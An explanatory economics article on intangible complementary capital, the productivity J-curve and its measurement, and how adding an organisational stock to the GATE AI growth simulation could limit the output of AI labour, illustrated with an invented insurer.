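# Intangible complementary capital as a limit on output in AI growth models

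## Background: AI growth simulations and intangible capital

Intangible complementary capital is the reorganisation, training, data and working procedures that a firm must accumulate before a new technology yields much output. Economists turned to the idea largely to explain why computers took so long to raise productivity. Economists and AI researchers now build AI growth simulations, which project how output might rise as AI systems take over human work. In a simulation that omits this capital, AI becomes productive as soon as someone can pay to run it, so the projected growth may come too early.

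### How an AI growth simulation works

An AI growth simulation is a computer model that projects an economy forward in time. Spending on chips, data centres and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With more effective compute, developers can train systems that do a larger share of the tasks people now do, and firms can run more copies of those systems on each task. The extra work raises output. People consume part of the output and invest the rest, some of it in more computing power, and the cycle repeats.

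The research group Epoch AI describes this "automation feedback loop" as the core dynamic of its simulation, *GATE* (2025), and presents the results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do. Output has the same role in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that helps to build better AI. In that paper, AI capability raises output, which pays for further inputs.

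The loop can produce very fast growth because it lets investment add labour as well as machines. In an ordinary growth model, a country can build machines as fast as it saves, but its workforce grows only as fast as its population. Each new machine therefore has fewer workers to go with it and adds less output than the one before. Once AI systems can do the work, spending on compute also adds labour, which removes much of this limit. The amount of growth then depends on whatever else production needs.

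### Production functions, capital stocks and productivity

The step from work to output runs through a production function, a formula that gives the amount an economy or firm can produce from given amounts of inputs. A common textbook version is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1 − α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is a number between zero and one that sets how much capital matters. If α is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by about 26%, while doubling capital and labour together doubles it. An AI growth simulation replaces L with the combined work of people and AI systems. The AI part of that total is AI labour (X): the amount of work that deployed AI systems could do if nothing else limited them.

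The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP). Statisticians cannot observe it directly, so they calculate its growth by taking output growth and subtracting the part explained by growth in measured capital and labour. If output grows by 3% in a year, and capital and labour each account for one percentage point, TFP growth is 1%. Economists have long called this remainder a "measure of our ignorance" because it includes the effects of every input that statisticians failed to count, as well as those of better technology.

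Capital is a stock, an amount that exists at a point in time, like the number of vans a firm owns. Investment is a flow, the number of vans it buys in a year. Depreciation is the part of the stock that wears out or goes out of date over the same year. The three fit together in one rule:

K(next year) = (1 − δ) · K(this year) + I(this year)

Here I is investment and δ is the share of the stock that depreciates each year. A firm with 100 vans that scraps 10 and buys 15 begins the next year with 105.

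The same rule can describe intangible capital. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) applied it to each type of capital a firm holds, including types that never appear on its balance sheet. General purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, spread through most of the economy and keep improving. They argued that these technologies require firms to create new business processes, develop managerial experience, train workers and patch software. Their paper is the main starting point for thinking about intangible capital in the case of AI.

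### An invented example: an insurer's claims department

The insurer in this example does not exist and all of its figures are illustrations.

An insurer settles 100,000 claims a year. It rents AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, which could handle 80,000 of those claims from first report to payment. Measured in claims, the insurer's AI labour, X, is 80,000. In the first year, the agents handle only 15,000. The insurer's three computer systems hold conflicting records of who is covered for what. The written procedures leave out much of what experienced handlers do, and few handlers know how to check an agent's work. A supervisor must also sign every payment that a person did not prepare, and the supervisors together can read only 60 files a day, or 15,000 over 250 working days.

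Those 15,000 claims are the insurer's usable AI services (E), the part of AI labour that reaches production. Renting more agents would leave the number where it is. Cleaning the records would do little by itself either, since the files would simply reach the supervisors' desks sooner. To close the gap the insurer has to do four kinds of work:

- Data infrastructure. It merges the three record systems, corrects the errors and gives the agents one reliable place to look up a policy.
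- Process reengineering. It writes down how handlers really settle claims, drops steps that date from the days of paper files, and fixes the points at which a claim must pass from an agent to a person.
- Retraining. Handlers who used to prepare files learn to review them, and to recognise the mistakes that agents tend to make.
- Organisational redesign. It changes who approves what, so that agents pay small claims without a signature, supervisors read a sample, and a named manager answers for errors.

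The insurer's stock of intangible complements (S) is the accumulated result of this work, and its intangible investment (J) is the amount it adds to that stock in a year. Some of the stock overlaps with what economists call organisation capital, which *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) defines as durable, firm-specific knowledge that comes from learning by doing and makes production more efficient. A reviewer's sense of which files deserve a second look would count as organisation capital, but a merged database would not.

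Suppose the insurer spends $10 million a year on the four kinds of work, and that a fifth of the stock loses its value each year because trained handlers leave, the insurer changes its policies, and newer agents need different procedures. The rule for vans now reads

S(next year) = (1 − δ) · S(this year) + J(this year)

with δ equal to 0.2. Starting from nothing, the stock stands at $10 million after one year, $18 million after two, $24.4 million after three and $33.6 million after five. It creeps towards $50 million and stops there, because a fifth of $50 million is $10 million and the whole of each year's spending then goes on replacing what has been lost. The rate of one fifth is only a convenient number. The real rate matters a good deal, since a stock that wears out quickly costs more to hold at any given level.

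### Why these efforts count as capital

When an insurer's claims handlers spend a week correcting policy records, they do not settle claims that week. The insurer gives up output now to process claims more cheaply for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a similar trade in a firm that wants to become more "data-driven". While its staff build online ordering and teach customers to use it, they cannot produce more goods for sale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reason that, at the margin, the present value of what the firm builds equals the cost of building it, just as economists assume for the purchase of a machine.

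Capital need not be physical. In its draft chapter on assets for the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP, the United Nations defines fixed assets as produced assets that are used repeatedly or continuously in production for more than one year, and adds that physical durability is not their distinguishing feature. A redesigned approval procedure essentially fits this definition, although statisticians do not generally record it as an asset.

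In a growth simulation, treating an insurer's reorganisation as a rise in productivity, A, rather than in intangible capital, S, hides the output given up to reorganise. S rises only if somebody gives up output to build it, whereas A either stays constant or rises by a rule that need not involve the firm's spending. For some other purposes, counting reorganisation as part of A is harmless.

### Why a stock differs from a fixed delay

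A modeller could also represent slow adoption with a fixed delay, for example by assuming that AI systems reach production three years after they become available. This is easy to program, and it shifts the whole path of output three years later. It also means that nothing the firm does can change the delay.

When intangible capital is modelled as a stock, the wait depends on spending. If the insurer invests $20 million a year instead of $10 million, and the extra money is equally productive, its stock reaches $36 million after two years, more than it would reach in five years at the lower rate. If it invests $10 million a year but stops after the third year, the stock falls from $24.4 million to $19.5 million a year later and $15.6 million the year after, and some claims may have to go back to human handlers. A fixed delay cannot represent either case, or the difference between two firms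 that start on the same day with very different amounts of preparation.

The standard precedent is factory electrification. At first, manufacturers often added electric motors to plants laid out for steam. The large gains came when firms put a motor on each machine, moved to single-storey buildings and rearranged the flow of work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judged the resulting rise in output per unit of capital and labour more important than the energy savings. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the slow start to how unprofitable it was to replace plants that still worked, and link the later surge partly to the favourable investment climate of the 1920s. The timing therefore followed the incentive to invest, as it would with a capital stock, though much of what manufacturers had to replace was buildings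 and shafts rather than procedures.

Recent data on AI adoption also suggest that accumulated preparation matters. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) relates firms' adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, to their accumulated past spending per employee on research, software, and selling, general and administrative (SG&A) costs. SG&A spending, a rough proxy for investment in organisation, had the strongest association with adoption. This evidence is only suggestive, because SG&A also includes ordinary running costs, and well-managed firms may both spend more on organisation and adopt new tools sooner.

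### Why company and national accounts show so little of it

If the insurer reports under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), it must treat spending on training, and on reorganising part or all of the company, as an expense of the current year. The standard does this even though it describes such spending as intended to bring future benefits. Employees can leave and take their skills with them, so the company usually has too little control over the benefits of training to count them as its own. Once the company has expensed an item, it cannot later record that item as an asset.

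Even when a project qualifies as an asset, most of the spending on it can be recorded as an expense. In an example in the standard, a firm spends 1,000 currency units in a year on a new production process but cannot show until December that the process meets the tests for an asset. It records the 100 spent in December as an asset and the other 900 as an expense.

American rules let companies record somewhat more of this spending as an asset. According to Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from an accounting firm, a company that subscribes to an AI platform can often capitalise the cost of connecting it to internal systems and building data pipelines, which means spreading that cost over several years. It must expense vendor comparisons, early trials, user training and, normally, the subscription fee. KPMG notes that training and data conversion remain immediate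 expenses under a revision of the American software rule. In the United States, our insurer could therefore record its pipelines as an asset, but not the retraining of its handlers or the conversion of its old policy records.

National statistics have similar gaps. A United Nations handbook explains that the 2025 System of National Accounts now counts digital data as an asset, so one of the four components is becoming partly visible in these statistics. The OECD still describes the coverage of intangibles such as data and organisational capital as limited, even though the spread of AI makes them more important.

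Firms probably spend substantial sums on intangible complementary capital. Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that, in the earlier computer era, each dollar of hardware investment required at least $1.70 of complementary spending on software, data systems and organisational overhaul. Only part of that spending was for reorganisation, and the ratio may differ for AI. But when firms record spending on this scale as an ordinary expense, measured productivity is too low while they are building the capital and too high once the benefits arrive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues named this pattern the productivity J-curve.

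### The stock that a simulation leaves out

A modeller who wants to include S thus cannot take it from a statistical table, as one can with buildings or machines. *GATE* tracks labour, physical capital, computing hardware and effective compute, among other things, but has no stock that represents how firms organise their work. Adding one might delay the rise in output without changing its final level, or it might keep output lower for as long as AI labour grew faster than firms could reorganise around it. Much depends on how far additional AI labour can make up for a shortage of S, and on how quickly firms can turn money into working procedures and trained people.

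The other question is whether AI could itself build the stock of intangible capital. The insurer's agents could probably reconcile the three record systems and draft the new procedures. It is less clear that they could retrain the handlers or settle who is responsible when a claim is wrongly refused. If AI can do all four kinds of work, the cheap AI labour that a simulation projects could be used to remove the limit on its own use. If even one kind still needs people, the insurer's agents may have to wait for people to do it.

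## How unmeasured intangible investment distorts productivity figures

The productivity J-curve arises because statisticians miss intangible capital twice, first as output while a firm is building it and then as an input once the firm is using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues derived a formula for the combined error. To apply it, they had to estimate how much unrecorded investment accompanies each dollar of recorded investment. A modeller who wanted to add intangible complements (S) to an AI growth simulation would need the same estimate.

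### Missing output and missing input

Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer's staff and equipment can produce $100 million of claims services a year if nobody works on reorganisation. The insurer moves a tenth of them to reorganisation, which adds $10 million a year to S. As before, a fifth of S loses its value each year. Each dollar of S held at the start of a year adds 30 cents to that year's output. At a discount rate of 10%, the extra output is worth exactly what the insurer gave up to get it.

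| Year | S at start of year ($ million) | Output from S ($ million) | Measured output ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 93 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 7.3 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 33.6 | 10.1 | 100.1 |
| Long run | 50 | 15 | 105 |

The insurer's staff, equipment and true productivity all stay the same. A statistician who cannot observe S would report that productivity fell by 10% in the first year, recovered by the sixth and eventually settled 5% above where it began. This is the productivity J-curve for a single firm, and economists have looked for the same dip in data on manufacturing plants.

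Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if intangible investment is worth what it costs, errors in the level of productivity cancel out over time in present value. Errors in the growth rate, which is the figure most people quote and the one the formula describes, need not cancel.

### From installation costs to the value of a firm

The model begins with a firm that sells in a competitive market and has the production function

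Y = F(K, L, I, A)

where K, L and A are capital, labour and productivity, as before, and I is the amount of new capital that the firm installs that year. Investment appears in the function because installing capital disrupts production. Workers stop the line, or leave their usual jobs to learn the new equipment. Economists call the lost output an adjustment cost, and they generally assume that it rises more than in proportion to the speed of installation. This is why a firm cannot cheaply copy a competitor's entire capital stock in a month.

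Suppose a machine costs $1 million and the firm loses $200,000 of output while installing it. A firm that maximises its value keeps buying machines until the last one is worth just what it costs to buy and install. At that point, an installed machine adds $1.2 million to the firm's value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write z for the purchase price and λ for the value of an installed unit, so λ/z is 1.2 in this example. They call λ a "shadow price" because firms don't trade installed machines on a market.

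The model also assumes constant returns to scale: doubling every input doubles output. Under these assumptions, the value of the whole firm is the sum of its capital stocks, each multiplied by its shadow price:

V = λ₁K₁ + λ₂K₂ + …

If there were no adjustment costs and every asset were on the books, each λ would equal its z, and a firm's market value would equal the replacement cost of its assets.

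Now suppose the firm has to train specialists whenever it buys computers. The training does not appear on its balance sheet. But investors know that computers with trained staff will earn more than computers alone, so they pay more for the firm's shares. If every $1 of computers comes with $2 of training, and both are worth their cost, then each recorded dollar of computers corresponds to $3 of market value. The ratio λ/z, called the intangible multiplier, is then 3. Subtracting one gives the hidden investment per recorded dollar, here $2.

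### The error formula

National accounts would include the $1 spent on computers and leave out the $2 spent on training. As a share of measured output, the missing investment is

m = (λ/z − 1) · (zI/Y)

where zI/Y is the share of output that goes to recorded investment in computers. If hidden investment grows at the same rate as recorded investment, g_I, then leaving it out lowers measured output growth by m · g_I.

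The error on the input side takes one more step. With constant returns, wages and capital income together use up the whole of output. Counting the hidden investment raises output by m. Wages do not change, so capital income must be higher by m as well. A statistician who leaves it out therefore gives too little weight to the growth of capital, g_K, and credits the remaining m · g_K to productivity. Subtracting the second error from the first gives

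true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) · (zI/Y) · (g_I − g_K)

A positive result means that official figures understate productivity growth.

In a hypothetical example, the multiplier is 3 and a technology receives 2% of output as recorded investment, so hidden investment is 4% of output. In the early years, hidden investment grows by 30% a year and the stock of hidden capital by 15%. The missing output lowers measured TFP growth by 1.2 percentage points and the missing input raises it by 0.6, so official figures understate TFP growth by 0.6 points. Later, hidden investment growth slows to 5% while the stock, still catching up, grows by 12%. The missing output now lowers measured growth by 0.2 points and the missing input raises it by 0.48, so official figures overstate TFP growth by 0.28 points. If reported TFP growth were 1% in both periods, the true rate would be 1.6% in the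 early years and 0.72% in the later ones.

The example holds the investment share at 2%, which is realistic only for a short period. In an economy growing at 3%, investment that grows by 30% a year doubles its share of output in about three years, and the error doubles too.

The error in TFP growth disappears when intangible investment and intangible capital grow at the same rate, however large the capital stock is, so the size of the error can't be used to infer the size of the stock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern in research and development (R&D). American firms have large intangible assets associated with R&D, but they have invested in it at a steady pace for decades, so the unmeasured output and unmeasured input nearly offset each other.

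Brynjolfsson and colleagues define g_K in two ways in their 2018 draft. When they first state the formula, it is the growth of capital overall, but a later equation uses the growth of each type of capital separately, as the example above does. If g_K were instead the growth of all capital, at 3% a year, official figures would understate growth by 1.08 points in the early years. They would still understate it by 0.08 points in the later years, because investment would still be growing faster than capital as a whole. In their estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that the intangible stock grows as fast as measured capital. The stock that goes with a young technology probably grows faster, in which case the method overstates the early error and puts the turning point too late.

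### Estimating the multiplier from share prices

National statistics provide at least rough values for everything in the formula except λ/z. To estimate λ/z, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the equation for the value of a firm. If market value is the sum of capital stocks, each multiplied by its shadow price, then a regression on data from many firms can estimate the shadow prices by finding the weights that best fit the data.

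Their data cover publicly held American companies from 1961 to 2017, with about 665,000 observations. They measured market value as the book value of debt, plus preferred stock, plus the value of the ordinary shares at the end of the year. The basic specification was

market value = β₀ + β₁ · (total assets) + β₂ · (R&D stock) + industry-and-year effects + error

The R&D stock is a firm's accumulated past spending on research, less depreciation. Industry-and-year effects restrict the comparison to firms in the same industry in the same year, so a boom in pharmaceutical shares, for example, does not by itself make research look valuable. Other versions left these effects out or compared each firm with itself over time. Some added a stock of past SG&A spending as a rough proxy for investment in organisation.

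The coefficient on total assets was between 1.00 and 1.02 in every version, so investors valued ordinary recorded assets at almost exactly their book value. The coefficient on R&D ranged from 1.85 to 2.98, meaning that a dollar of accumulated research went with roughly two to three dollars of market value. It was highest when the regression included industry-and-year effects but no SG&A stock, and lowest when it compared each firm with itself over time and included SG&A. Part of the apparent premium on research was evidently a premium on organisation that research-intensive firms also had.

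Computers are closer to the case of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no comparable firm-level data for them and borrowed a multiplier from older work. In *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, Brynjolfsson and Yang had studied more than 1,000 American firms over eight years and found that an extra dollar of computer capital was associated with up to ten dollars of market value, a premium that other kinds of capital did not have. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) later estimated as much as $11.80 per dollar in *Intangible Assets*.

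When investors value a firm at ten dollars more for each dollar of computers it owns, the natural explanation is that firms with many computers also tend to have other valuable things that accountants do not record. It would be odd to pay that much for the computers alone, since any rival could buy the same machines at the ordinary price. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about $4 and a 95% range of roughly $4 to $20. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a multiplier of 10 for both hardware and software, and repeated the calculation with 5, 3 and 2.

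### How large the correction is

In their 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures showed, once they adjusted for intangibles related to computer hardware and software. A 2018 draft of the paper, which also included R&D, put the gap at 22%. Both figures are cumulative, and a 15.9% gap that builds up over about fifty years corresponds to an average error in growth of only about 0.3 percentage points a year.

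Most of the gap comes from software. In Syverson's 2022 slides, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the correction for 2016 at 12.4% for software and 3.7% for hardware. Hardware investment had slowed, so the stock was growing faster than new investment and official figures had begun to overstate TFP growth slightly. Software investment was still growing quickly for most of the period. By the estimates in the 2018 draft, official figures understated TFP growth by 1.6 percentage points a year at the end of the 1990s, by almost nothing in 2010 and by 0.86 points at the end of 2016. The software curve dipped more than once because firms increased their spending in waves.

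These corrections do not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Corrected growth fell from 2.53% to 0.85%, a larger drop. Official figures understated growth in both periods, but more so in the first, when firms were investing heavily in computers. Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had worsened at about the time the slowdown began. However, the calculation holds the multiplier constant, so the result could change if each dollar of software came with more reorganisation after 2004 than before.

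The 2018 draft also contains an early calculation for AI, now mainly of historical interest. American GDP growth averaged 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17% from 2010 to 2017. The difference of 0.55 percentage points, applied to a GDP of $19.5 trillion, is about $107 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an estimate that companies invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. Hidden investment could account for the $107 billion of missing output if each dollar invested in AI came with between $2.70 and $4.10 of it. They judged this plausible because the ratio for computers was much higher.

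They acknowledged that AI investment had been far smaller a few years earlier, so it could not explain the weak growth of the early 2010s. The calculation has another problem. If firms produce $107 billion of unrecorded output every year, measured GDP is 0.55% too low every year, but its growth rate is too low only in the first year. To take 0.55 points off growth every year, the unrecorded amount would have to rise by about $107 billion each year. The figure works better as an estimate of how far hidden investment might lower the level of measured GDP. The 2022 slides use a similar calculation this way. They combine a forecast of $1.9 billion of AI investment in Australia with an assumed $5 of hidden investment per dollar, which puts Australian GDP about 0.4% above the official figure.

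The $5 is an assumption, and neither calculation estimates a multiplier for AI. The multiplier for computers may be a poor substitute because a firm that rents AI agents through a subscription may record little or no investment. The same reorganisation could therefore appear as a very high multiplier in one firm and as no multiplier in another.

### Monopoly profits

The regression attributes all of a firm's extra market value to assets it paid to build, but investors also pay for monopoly profits. Suppose a retailer spends $10 million on a delivery system that no rival can copy, and the system raises the value of its shares by $30 million. The regression would count all $30 million as investment, although the retailer gave up only $10 million of output to build the system.

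The model of Brynjolfsson and colleagues excludes monopoly profits by assumption, since its firm takes prices as given and has constant returns to scale. Their results also offer some evidence against such profits. If large, profitable firms had inflated values, one would expect a premium on all of their assets, but the coefficient on total assets is close to one, which suggests little general premium. This does not rule out monopoly profits that depend on research or software in particular, such as those that patents are meant to produce.

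Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, tried to separate the two explanations by studying why American companies' investment had stayed weak while their market values rose. In theory, a firm should invest according to marginal q, the value of one more unit of capital. Share prices show only average Q, the average value of the capital it already has. Crouzet and Eberly divided the gap between average Q and marginal q into the value of installed intangibles, the monopoly profits (or "rents") earned on physical capital, and the rents earned on intangibles, which include the retailer's extra $20 million.

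In slides on an earlier version of the work, Crouzet (2020) attributed between one third and two thirds of the gap in the whole economy to intangibles, and more than two thirds in high-growth sectors. Both explanations therefore account for much of the gap. The proportions may not be the same for computers and software, but if they were, the 15.9% correction would shrink to between 5% and 11%. Even that range could be too high if part of the intangible share consists of rents on intangibles, since those rents are not forgone output. The direction of the error would be the same, because any multiplier above one has the same sign in the formula.

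### Investor optimism

Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, notes that inferring a firm's intangible capital from its share price works only if the price reflects what the firm is really worth. Robert Hall had used this method to argue that American companies accumulated an enormous stock of intangible capital in the 1990s. Share prices, especially those of technology companies, fell sharply from 2000, so either much of that capital lost its value within a couple of years or investors had overestimated it.

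Brynjolfsson and colleagues explicitly assume efficient pricing. They regard forward-looking share prices as an advantage, because investors can value a reorganisation years before it raises output. Industry-and-year effects remove a rise in share prices that affects all firms in an industry alike, but they do not remove excessive enthusiasm for the firms that invest most in a fashionable technology, which is the kind of mispricing most likely to occur with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the R&D regression separately for each year, the coefficient varied substantially, rising and falling with the stock market, although a firm's stock of working procedures presumably changes more slowly.

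If the market values of firms that invest in AI rose before their revenue did, the firms might be building useful capital that investors already recognised, or investors might be too hopeful. Only later revenue could show which was true. Measuring the capital directly would help, but Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019), in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, note that good measures of the intangible stock that accompanies IT have been hard to obtain.

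### Adjustment costs

Even with competitive firms and sensible investors, the multiplier would combine the value of hidden assets, such as training, with the adjustment cost of installing the recorded assets, such as the $200,000 of output lost while a firm installs a machine. Both raise the value of installed capital above its purchase price, and a regression on share prices cannot separate them.

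Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this and suggest treating adjustment costs as a part of intangible investment that grows more than proportionally with recorded investment. Cummins (2002) had gone further and argued that intangible capital is itself an adjustment cost and should not count as a separate factor of production. In that view, intangible capital is the distinctive way a firm gets value from its inputs, so its value equals the difference between what those inputs are worth once installed and what they cost beforehand.

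The distinction between adjustment costs and hidden assets hardly matters for correcting productivity statistics, since either way the firm has given up output that statisticians did not count, but it matters a lot for a growth simulation. A firm can reduce its adjustment costs by installing AI more slowly, but it must still pay for a necessary database merger and for maintaining the result. If the multiplier of 10 for computers consists mostly of adjustment costs, then S is fairly small and the main penalty comes from installing AI quickly. If it consists mostly of hidden assets, then even a firm that installs AI slowly needs several dollars of S for each dollar of technology. A modeller who took the full multiplier as the size of S and then added a separate adjustment cost for installing AI would count some of the same cost twice.

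### Why the correction does not put a cap on output

The J-curve formula corrects productivity figures by accounting for the output that firms gave up to build intangibles and the growth that statisticians wrongly credited to productivity. It does not show how much output a firm would lose if it had plenty of AI but too few intangibles.

The model's production function has constant returns to scale, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not specify how easily one input can replace another, because growth accounting does not require it. The method multiplies the growth of each input by its current share of income and adds up the results. The calculation is the same whether or not extra AI labour could easily make up for poor procedures. If the insurer doubled the number of agents it rents and still settled 15,000 claims, growth accounting would show more input, the same output and a fall in TFP.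 A statistician could not tell from that figure whether the agents were bad at the work or the supervisors had run out of time.

The other reason is that the method estimates hidden capital by assuming that every dollar of recorded investment brings a fixed amount of intangible investment with it. Suppose a modeller used this rule in a simulation, with $5 of intangible investment for every $1 spent on AI. Investing in AI would become more expensive, and measured productivity would follow a J-curve. But S would keep up with AI however fast AI grew, so no firm in the simulation could run short of it. The insurer is already short of S, because it can rent agents for 80,000 claims a year but has the records, procedures and supervisors for only 15,000.

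## How the stock would limit output in a simulation

A simulation can represent the insurer's shortage of intangible complements (S) only if its production function allows a lack of S to limit output. Epoch AI's *GATE* is a convenient starting point because its equations and default values are public. *GATE* uses S for software efficiency, but here S still means intangible complements.

### From effective compute to output

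The first equation gives the share of labour tasks that AI systems can do:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

C is the effective compute used to train the most capable system, with an allowance for letting the system run longer on hard problems. The share stays at f₀ until C reaches C₀, then rises to 100% at C₁ and stays there. By default, f₀ is 10%, C₀ is about 10^30.5 operations and C₁ is 10^36.5. With these values, each tenfold increase in C between C₀ and C₁ adds 15 percentage points to the share.

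The next equation converts the compute used to run AI systems into "digital workers":

Nᵢ = (compute assigned to task i) / (compute needed to match one person at task i)

The default requirement rises from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. AI labour, X, is the sum of Nᵢ over all tasks.

If AI can do a task, the work done on it is Tᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ, where Lᵢ is the number of people assigned to it. Otherwise, only the people count. *GATE* then combines all tasks into a single measure of labour:

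T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When the elasticity is below one, a scarce input limits how much output can rise by adding more of the others. The default ρ of −0.65 gives an elasticity of about 0.61, so tasks that only people can do limit the whole economy's output.

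With the default settings, output is then

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

where K is physical capital and A, total factor productivity, stays constant.

None of these equations, and none of the stocks that *GATE* carries from year to year, describes how firms organise their work. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) specifies that the automated share refers to what AI systems can do, which may be more than they actually do. But in the equations, a capable system needs only compute to start work. An insurer in *GATE* that rented agents for 80,000 claims would settle all of them in the first year.

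### The frictions that GATE includes

*GATE* makes rapid investment expensive. If a country adds physical capital worth I to an existing stock K in one year, it pays

I + a · I² / (2K)

with a equal to one year by default. Adding 20% to the stock costs 10% more than the ordinary price, and adding 100% costs 50% more. The penalty is much steeper for computing hardware. If new hardware equals a share g of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its price by

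[(1 + 2g)⁴ − 1] / (8g)

Increasing the stock by half costs 3.75 times the ordinary price, and doubling it costs ten times as much as the ordinary price. Epoch AI based these settings on the difficulty of expanding chip production, including the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory.

Such costs limit how fast the economy can acquire AI labour, but not how fast firms can put it to use. A modeller could imitate slow reorganisation by raising these costs, but the simulated economy would then have too few chips, whereas the insurer has plenty of agents and too few supervisors.

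Epoch AI acknowledges a long list of limitations in *GATE*. The model leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, the supply of training data, competition between AI companies and the creation of new tasks. It reduces all progress in algorithms to one number and uses a single, constant ρ for the relationship between human and AI work, although this relationship probably varies between tasks and changes over time. Workers whose tasks AI takes over in the model either move to other tasks at once or never work again, so there is no period of retraining. Retraining is one component of S, but Epoch AI discusses it as a problem for workers looking for jobs, and the list does not include organisational capital. Potlogea and Ho do mention a broader criticism, that *GATE* doesn't explicitly model the spread of technology through the economy.

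### Growth without an organisational stock

When it released *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In the default run that Potlogea and Ho describe, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when that share is between 50% and 70%.

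Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model with three optional additions. One reduces the return that investors expect from research, another makes them uncertain how far automation will go, and the last prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. They concluded that bottlenecks matter less than they had expected. That conclusion is fair for the bottlenecks they tested, but none of the additions stops a firm from using AI labour it already has.

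The model's investment figures are also far above actual investment. In the default run, 24% of world output goes to AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion, and the share is still around 15% with cautious investors and lower expected returns to research. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including regulation and the cost of robots, but they could not identify the main one. A shortage of S might be part of the explanation, since investors would pay less for AI labour that could not be used until firms reorganised.

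The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the 2027 forecast in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, and both put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. Fradkin could not imagine the world overcoming all the adjustment frictions in two years, and Benzell found it hard to picture a society reorganising so quickly. They thought very capable AI might well arrive soon, but doubted that it would raise GDP so fast. Fradkin also cited the productivity J-curve, and suggested that firms might already be restructuring around AI in ways that would not appear in output for five or ten years.

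Benzell also set the compute needed to automate everything to the most pessimistic value that the online version of *GATE* allows. Growth still reached 10% a year within a decade. This suggests that changing when AI becomes capable cannot answer their objection. The model needs something that separates what AI can do from how much it is used, and a modeller could put S in at least three places.

### S as a partner of AI labour

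The most direct approach is to make S an input that AI labour needs. The equations and numbers below are illustrations and are not part of *GATE*. Let usable AI services be

E = (½ · X^ρ + ½ · S^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This has the same form as *GATE*'s formula for combining tasks, but here ρ describes how easily AI labour can make up for missing procedures, data and training. X, S and E are each scaled to start at 1. The table shows what happens when AI labour grows and S does not.

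| Elasticity between X and S | E when X = 10 | E when X = 100 | Ceiling on E | E when X = 10 and S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10.00 | none | 4.47 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none | 5.24 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes E = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/S). As X grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at 0.5, so E can never reach 2. A tenfold increase in AI labour takes E most of the way to 2, and a further tenfold increase adds less than 9%. At an elasticity of one, E is the square root of X · S, so each tenfold increase in AI labour multiplies E by 3.16, however large X already is. A firm with more S still gets more from the same AI, but S is a bottleneck only when the elasticity is below one.

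An elasticity only slightly below one makes little practical difference. At 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, which few simulations would reach soon. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With an elasticity of 0.5, giving AI labour a weight of 90% and S only 10% would raise the ceiling from 2 to 10 times the starting level.

The last column shows why firms would want to build S. When X is 10, doubling S raises usable services by 83% at an elasticity of 0.5, but by 21% at an elasticity of 2. Firms gain more from investing in complements that are scarcer and harder to replace, so a simulation that held S fixed for long would exaggerate the shortage.

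A modeller could connect this to *GATE* by multiplying the digital workers on every task by E/X, the fraction of AI labour that firms can use. Suppose AI labour starts equal to the human workforce, spread evenly over the tasks AI can do, and then grows tenfold while physical capital stays fixed. If AI can do 30% of tasks, output rises by 18% when S is not needed and by 7% when S is fixed and the elasticity is 0.5. If AI can do every task, output triples in the first case and rises by 25% in the second.

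S makes such a difference at full automation because *GATE* has no comparable bottleneck of its own by then. While some tasks still need people, those tasks limit output, so extra AI labour has a modest effect with or without S. Once AI can do every task, a shortage of S could become the main constraint. Adding S would therefore change the later, explosive part of the path more than the beginning, unless firms had already built enough of it.

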